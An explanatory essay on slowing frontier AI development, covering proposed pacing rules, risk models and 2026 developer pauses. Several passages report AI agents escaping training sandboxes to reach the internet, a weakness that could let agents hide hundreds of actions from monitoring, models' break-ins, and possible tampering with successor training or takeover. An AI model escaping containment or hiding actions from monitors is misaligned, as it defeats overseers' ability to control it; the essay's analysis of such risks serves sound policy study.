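Software can shorten some delays to seconds, but faster computing does not speed up courts, legislatures or treaty negotiations. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that human institutions would not speed up to match. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during those 40 months, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If technology advanced ten times as fast, 40 months would bring as much change as 33 years do now.

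Suppose the technical part of a response takes six months, the political part takes 12, and the hazard doubles every 12 months. The overshoot is a factor of 2.8. If AI made everything ten times faster, the overshoot would still be 2.8, which is Sandberg's point about relative speed. But if the political part still took 12 months, the response time would be 12.6 months and the doubling time 1.2 months. The overshoot would then be a factor of about 1,450, if growth could continue for that long. Speeding up the technical part further would hardly help, because it would take only 0.6 of the 12.6 months.

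Some of this slowness has a purpose. A court needs time to hear both sides, and a legislature needs time to hear from the people a law would harm. AI could draft documents and summarise evidence faster, but it can't make a defendant ready for trial or persuade a rival government to trust an inspection.

The flash crash shows that institutions can act quickly on part of a problem. Regulators set up the advisory committee five days after the crash and had a pilot version of the single-share pauses in place in June. The full explanation followed in September and the committee's recommendations in February 2011. Regulators could start the pilot early because it was easy to change if it proved wrong. Punishment took longer in the Knight case, where the SEC issued its order more than 14 months after the 45-minute error.

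Legislatures can also do their slow work before an emergency by setting the conditions for a response and naming who may order it. For example, a law could let a regulator suspend a dangerous training run for 30 days while legislators decide what to do next. Such powers need limits and an expiry date, because officials may be tempted to use them for other purposes. The 30 days would help only if the suspension stopped the hazard from growing, so the slowest parts of the response still depend on slowing development.

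## Rules that slow development down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules that the US government could impose on its own. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

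### What each rule requires an inspector to see

Most of the rules limit *compute*, the computing power that a company divides between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The first four examples in the table come from the AI Futures Project, which also lists the supply of compute as a possible target. The last row shows what a cap on the growth of that supply might look like.

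| Rule | Example | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves a model |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Where the compute goes, and whether the company publishes its safety work |
| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which model does each piece of research |
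| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |
| Cap on compute growth | A company's compute may double once a year | How many advanced chips the company has, and where |

A *pause* needs the least preparation. Companies would still earn money from existing models, but they could stockpile training data for later and keep finding cheaper ways to run the models. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until other rules are ready.

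*Minimum compute shares* would leave 5% of a company's compute for capabilities research. Research would slow by a smaller factor than the cut in compute. Suppose a company used to spend half its compute on capabilities research, and quadrupling that compute doubles the speed of research. The tenfold cut from 50% to 5% then makes research about three times slower. The AI Futures Project also assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 2.2.

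Inspectors would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for it alone but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies that have to publish everything may keep their best algorithms out of the experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works. Companies could also cheat on the customer share by having an outside firm use their model to generate training data and send it back. The proposal would bar them from buying such data or training on customers' data.

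A *lag* slows research most when progress is fastest. A nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the leading model's time horizon if the leading models' horizon doubles every four months, and less than a twentieth if it doubles every two months. The lag also delays when a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training. To enforce the lag, inspectors must decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research, and any exemption for safety work gives companies a reason to relabel other projects as safety work.

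A *risk ceiling* directly limits each company's estimated risk. Several outside groups with an employee's access would estimate that risk for the coming period, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then lower its estimated risk by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a misbehaving model, without slowing the rest of its work. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if assessors apply it well. It is also the easiest to corrupt, because companies would press the assessors for lower estimates and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

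The example ceiling of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk works out to about 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the possible loss is far greater than the loss of an aircraft.

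Inspectors can check compliance with a *cap on compute growth* by counting chips and looking for the electricity that data centres use, without judging anyone's research. But the cap doesn't stop companies from finding better algorithms or using AI to speed up research, which are the main reasons to expect sudden acceleration. It would also miss a secret data centre.

### Why slower development is not automatically safer

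Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk that speed affects differently. *Step risk* comes from each advance, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. *State risk* builds up each month that a system exists and could cause a disaster.

Suppose a developer plans five new models. Each model adds 0.02 to the total hazard (the step risk), and each month adds 0.01 (the state risk). A total hazard of H gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small. With a new model every two months, the plan takes ten months, the step risk and state risk are 0.10 each, and the probability of disaster is 18%. With a new model every four months, the plan takes twenty months. The step risk is still 0.10, but the state risk doubles to 0.20, which raises the probability to 26%.

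Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the general formula for development without pauses or safety research:

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is the level of capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that level, t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Speed appears only in the first term, which grows when development slows down.

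Extra time helps only if people use it for protection, such as safety research, better monitoring or stronger security. A month's pause lowers the total hazard by roughly

m × A − w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of protective work removes, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of waiting for a month. In the example, A is 0.20 before the first new model and w is 0.01, so a pause pays off if a month's work removes more than 5% of the later hazard. When only one model remains, A is 0.04, and the work has to remove more than 25%.

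### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government can promise both that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead.

The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate coding (F = 0) to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (F = 1). In Gan's scenario, it has three main equations:

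dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

dS/dt = a × σ × y(s)

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Capability, F, grows with the compute spent on improving it, which is a share, x, of the company's total compute, K. K doubles every six months. The factor φ rises tenfold over the period because better models make better researchers.

Safety knowledge, S, grows faster when a larger share s of compute goes to safety research. The returns diminish, so raising s from 5% to 100% makes S grow only 2.74 times as fast. σ is the assumed monthly gain in S at the usual 5% share, and a is the true productivity of safety research as a multiple of the assumed productivity.

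The hazard per month, λ, combines state and step risk, and safety knowledge scales both down. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492. To bring it down to the ceiling, the company needs ln 57 ≈ 4.05 units of safety knowledge. Even with all its compute on safety research, it gains at most 0.236 units a month:

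4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule can keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation assumes the company spends all its compute on safety for the whole period, which would leave none for building the final model.

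Gan then considers a plan in which the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, while its compute quadruples. The company can then repeat the full-speed path a year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, whether both promises can be kept is an open question.

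If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the assumed productivity. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of initial research also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose only 4.1% of the value of five years of service.

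These numbers are one group's judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, 75% risk and one-year lead as examples, and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will take off and how hard it is to align. It also guessed that a regime of risk assessments could cut the risk to about 40%. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan derived a figure from the 40% guess by treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start.

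Different estimates would change these results. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum amount of safety research would fall from 17.2 months to about six. But if half of the safety knowledge became obsolete as models advanced, Gan's plan would need safety research to be more productive than assumed.

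Even with these changes, each kind of rule leaves something uncertain. If safety research turns out to be half as productive as assumed, the risk ceiling delays development by 25 months, far more than the one-year lead. With minimum compute shares, the dates stay the same but the risk rises. In the scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a lag on research models raises it by 16.8, because the company spends more time with dangerous systems.

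Even then, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability by 4.7 points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that a fast advance is no riskier than a slow one, which is doubtful if people need time to find each model's faults.

A monthly ceiling on hazard is also a weak guarantee by itself. If the hazard stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The 8% plan is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

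### Slowing early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in AI development, when the dangers are greatest and better AI systems can help with safety research. In essays published in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related argument for spending as long as possible in a "sweet spot" where AI systems are already useful for safety work but not yet able to overpower people. He calls the ability to slow down or stop when necessary *capability restraint*, and lists it alongside progress on safety and good evaluation of risks.

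In Gan's scenario, it is usually better to start a pause early, and starting too early usually adds less risk than starting too late. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the freed compute going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and half of the earlier knowledge fades. The best pause then starts after nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. In the basic scenario, a pause of this kind that starts in the last few weeks increases the risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous and there is little later hazard left to prevent.

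A second reason to start early is that slowing down takes practice. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published version of Paul Christiano's 2026 Hinton Lectures, summarises their advice as slowing down now until people have the security, governance and risk management to stop later. Christiano co-invented a standard method of training models from human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He says in the lectures that the known fixes for misbehaving models are promising but partial, and that the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way.

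The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin about when AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow aggressively before then, but they all support trying out moderate limits now. If everyone waits for full automation of coding, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that it has happened.

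### What happened when developers braked in 2026

| Developer | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
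| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | No end date |

OpenAI set conditions for ending its August pauses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted to run smaller training experiments, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before it started the largest run. It also stopped research tasks in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, and let each one resume only after assessing it. *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

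About three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's updated report. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed. The response therefore took about three hours, much less than the five days that passed before OpenAI described the incident. This time, nearly all the delay came after detection.

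During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The August work had evidently left serious gaps, and OpenAI admits that future models may find more.

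OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

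Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety by then. In the meantime, it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 others, and continued small-scale research.

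Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Anthropic's recent training runs ended about two months apart, so if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the company would slow by about a fifth. The real effect is probably smaller, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. Some faults also take people much longer than 14 days to find. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover the first of its models' break-ins.

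Critics doubt that these measures hold Anthropic back much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't see the original or new training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait. The company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The same critic accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

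Each developer chose its own conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them. The pauses show that companies can stop large projects and use the time productively. The pauses were also short. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks.

### Steady slowing, repeated halts or neither

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case for slowing down of any head of an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks today's models are good subjects for study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment work. He changed his mind partly because AI was speeding up its own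 development and partly because of the Hugging Face breach.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that the September essay committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders watch, while any slowdown depended on others. The November delay partly answers this objection. The essay's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier.

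Under these laws, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Authorities could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, though in Yudkowsky's comparison the wait would act more like the delayed neutrons.

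OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would barely slow a company with good safeguards but would stop one without them. The thresholds depend on measuring capability, and Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's preferred measure has weaknesses. A waiting period is cruder, but applying it requires only keeping track of dates and a rule about which models it covers.

The cap on progress that Barak wants could be calculated from the time people need to respond. If they need six months and the safety margin leaves room for one doubling of the hazard, the hazard must take at least six months to double. This calculation requires measuring the hazard itself, not just benchmark scores.

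Some advocates of slowing want companies to take five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025, so that nobody has to time a pause or decide when to end it. Others prefer to halt after every advance until researchers broadly agree that they understand the latest models. They argue that governments can enforce a halt more easily than a speed limit, and that judging when it is safe to resume is no harder than judging when it is safe to continue. Repeated halts fit step risk well because people check each advance before making the next. But the halts need an agreed standard of understanding, because without one a halt could last indefinitely while the state risk from existing models accumulated.

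The Institute for Progress, the American think tank where Fist works, proposes slowing development only if automated research crosses a severe-risk threshold set in advance. Governments would then encourage companies to move compute and staff to new applications or to safety work. This avoids needless delay if the danger never appears, but it works only if someone notices in time that the threshold has been crossed.

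The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, initially rejected Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese development. Several heads of AI companies supported the plan, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

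### Rivals, inspectors and incumbents

The most common objection is that a country that slows down will lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from the outputs of American models and from algorithms discovered in the United States, so slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones. Racing may not protect the lead, because American companies' security is too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing their best models.

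If each generation of models waited 60 to 90 days and the full wait delayed the next one, American companies would use up a one-year lead over China in four to six generations. An international agreement could allow much more time, and Amodei notes that the United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But a long agreement would also increase the hardware overhang that McAleese warns of. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that the Chinese threat is a weaker objection to a pause than he suggests.

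American companies also compete with each other. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Competitors may also need an exemption from antitrust law before they can agree on limits, which is why Amodei wants the government involved. Forethought suggests that each company set its own speed limit, with an exception if it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception makes the promise easier to make, but one careless company could release all the others from their limits.

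Any of these rules needs inspectors with access to the companies' internal work. Amodei promised evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, protected whistleblowers and heavy penalties would be enough for a domestic rule. Governments checking each other would also need tools such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and would have to look for data centres outside the agreement.

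Finally, rules could entrench the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that only large companies can afford the lawyers that such rules require, and that Amodei doesn't explain who will control the officials who can stop a model. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm that builds on existing models would be exempt, but one that tried to catch up would be covered.

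How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Suppose one company has 100,000 advanced chips and a challenger has 10,000. If each may double its compute once a year, the challenger can never close the gap. If the rule instead sets the same absolute limit for everyone, the challenger can catch up while the leader waits. Limits on compute also leave officials less discretion than limits based on risk estimates, so it is easier to see when officials favour one company.
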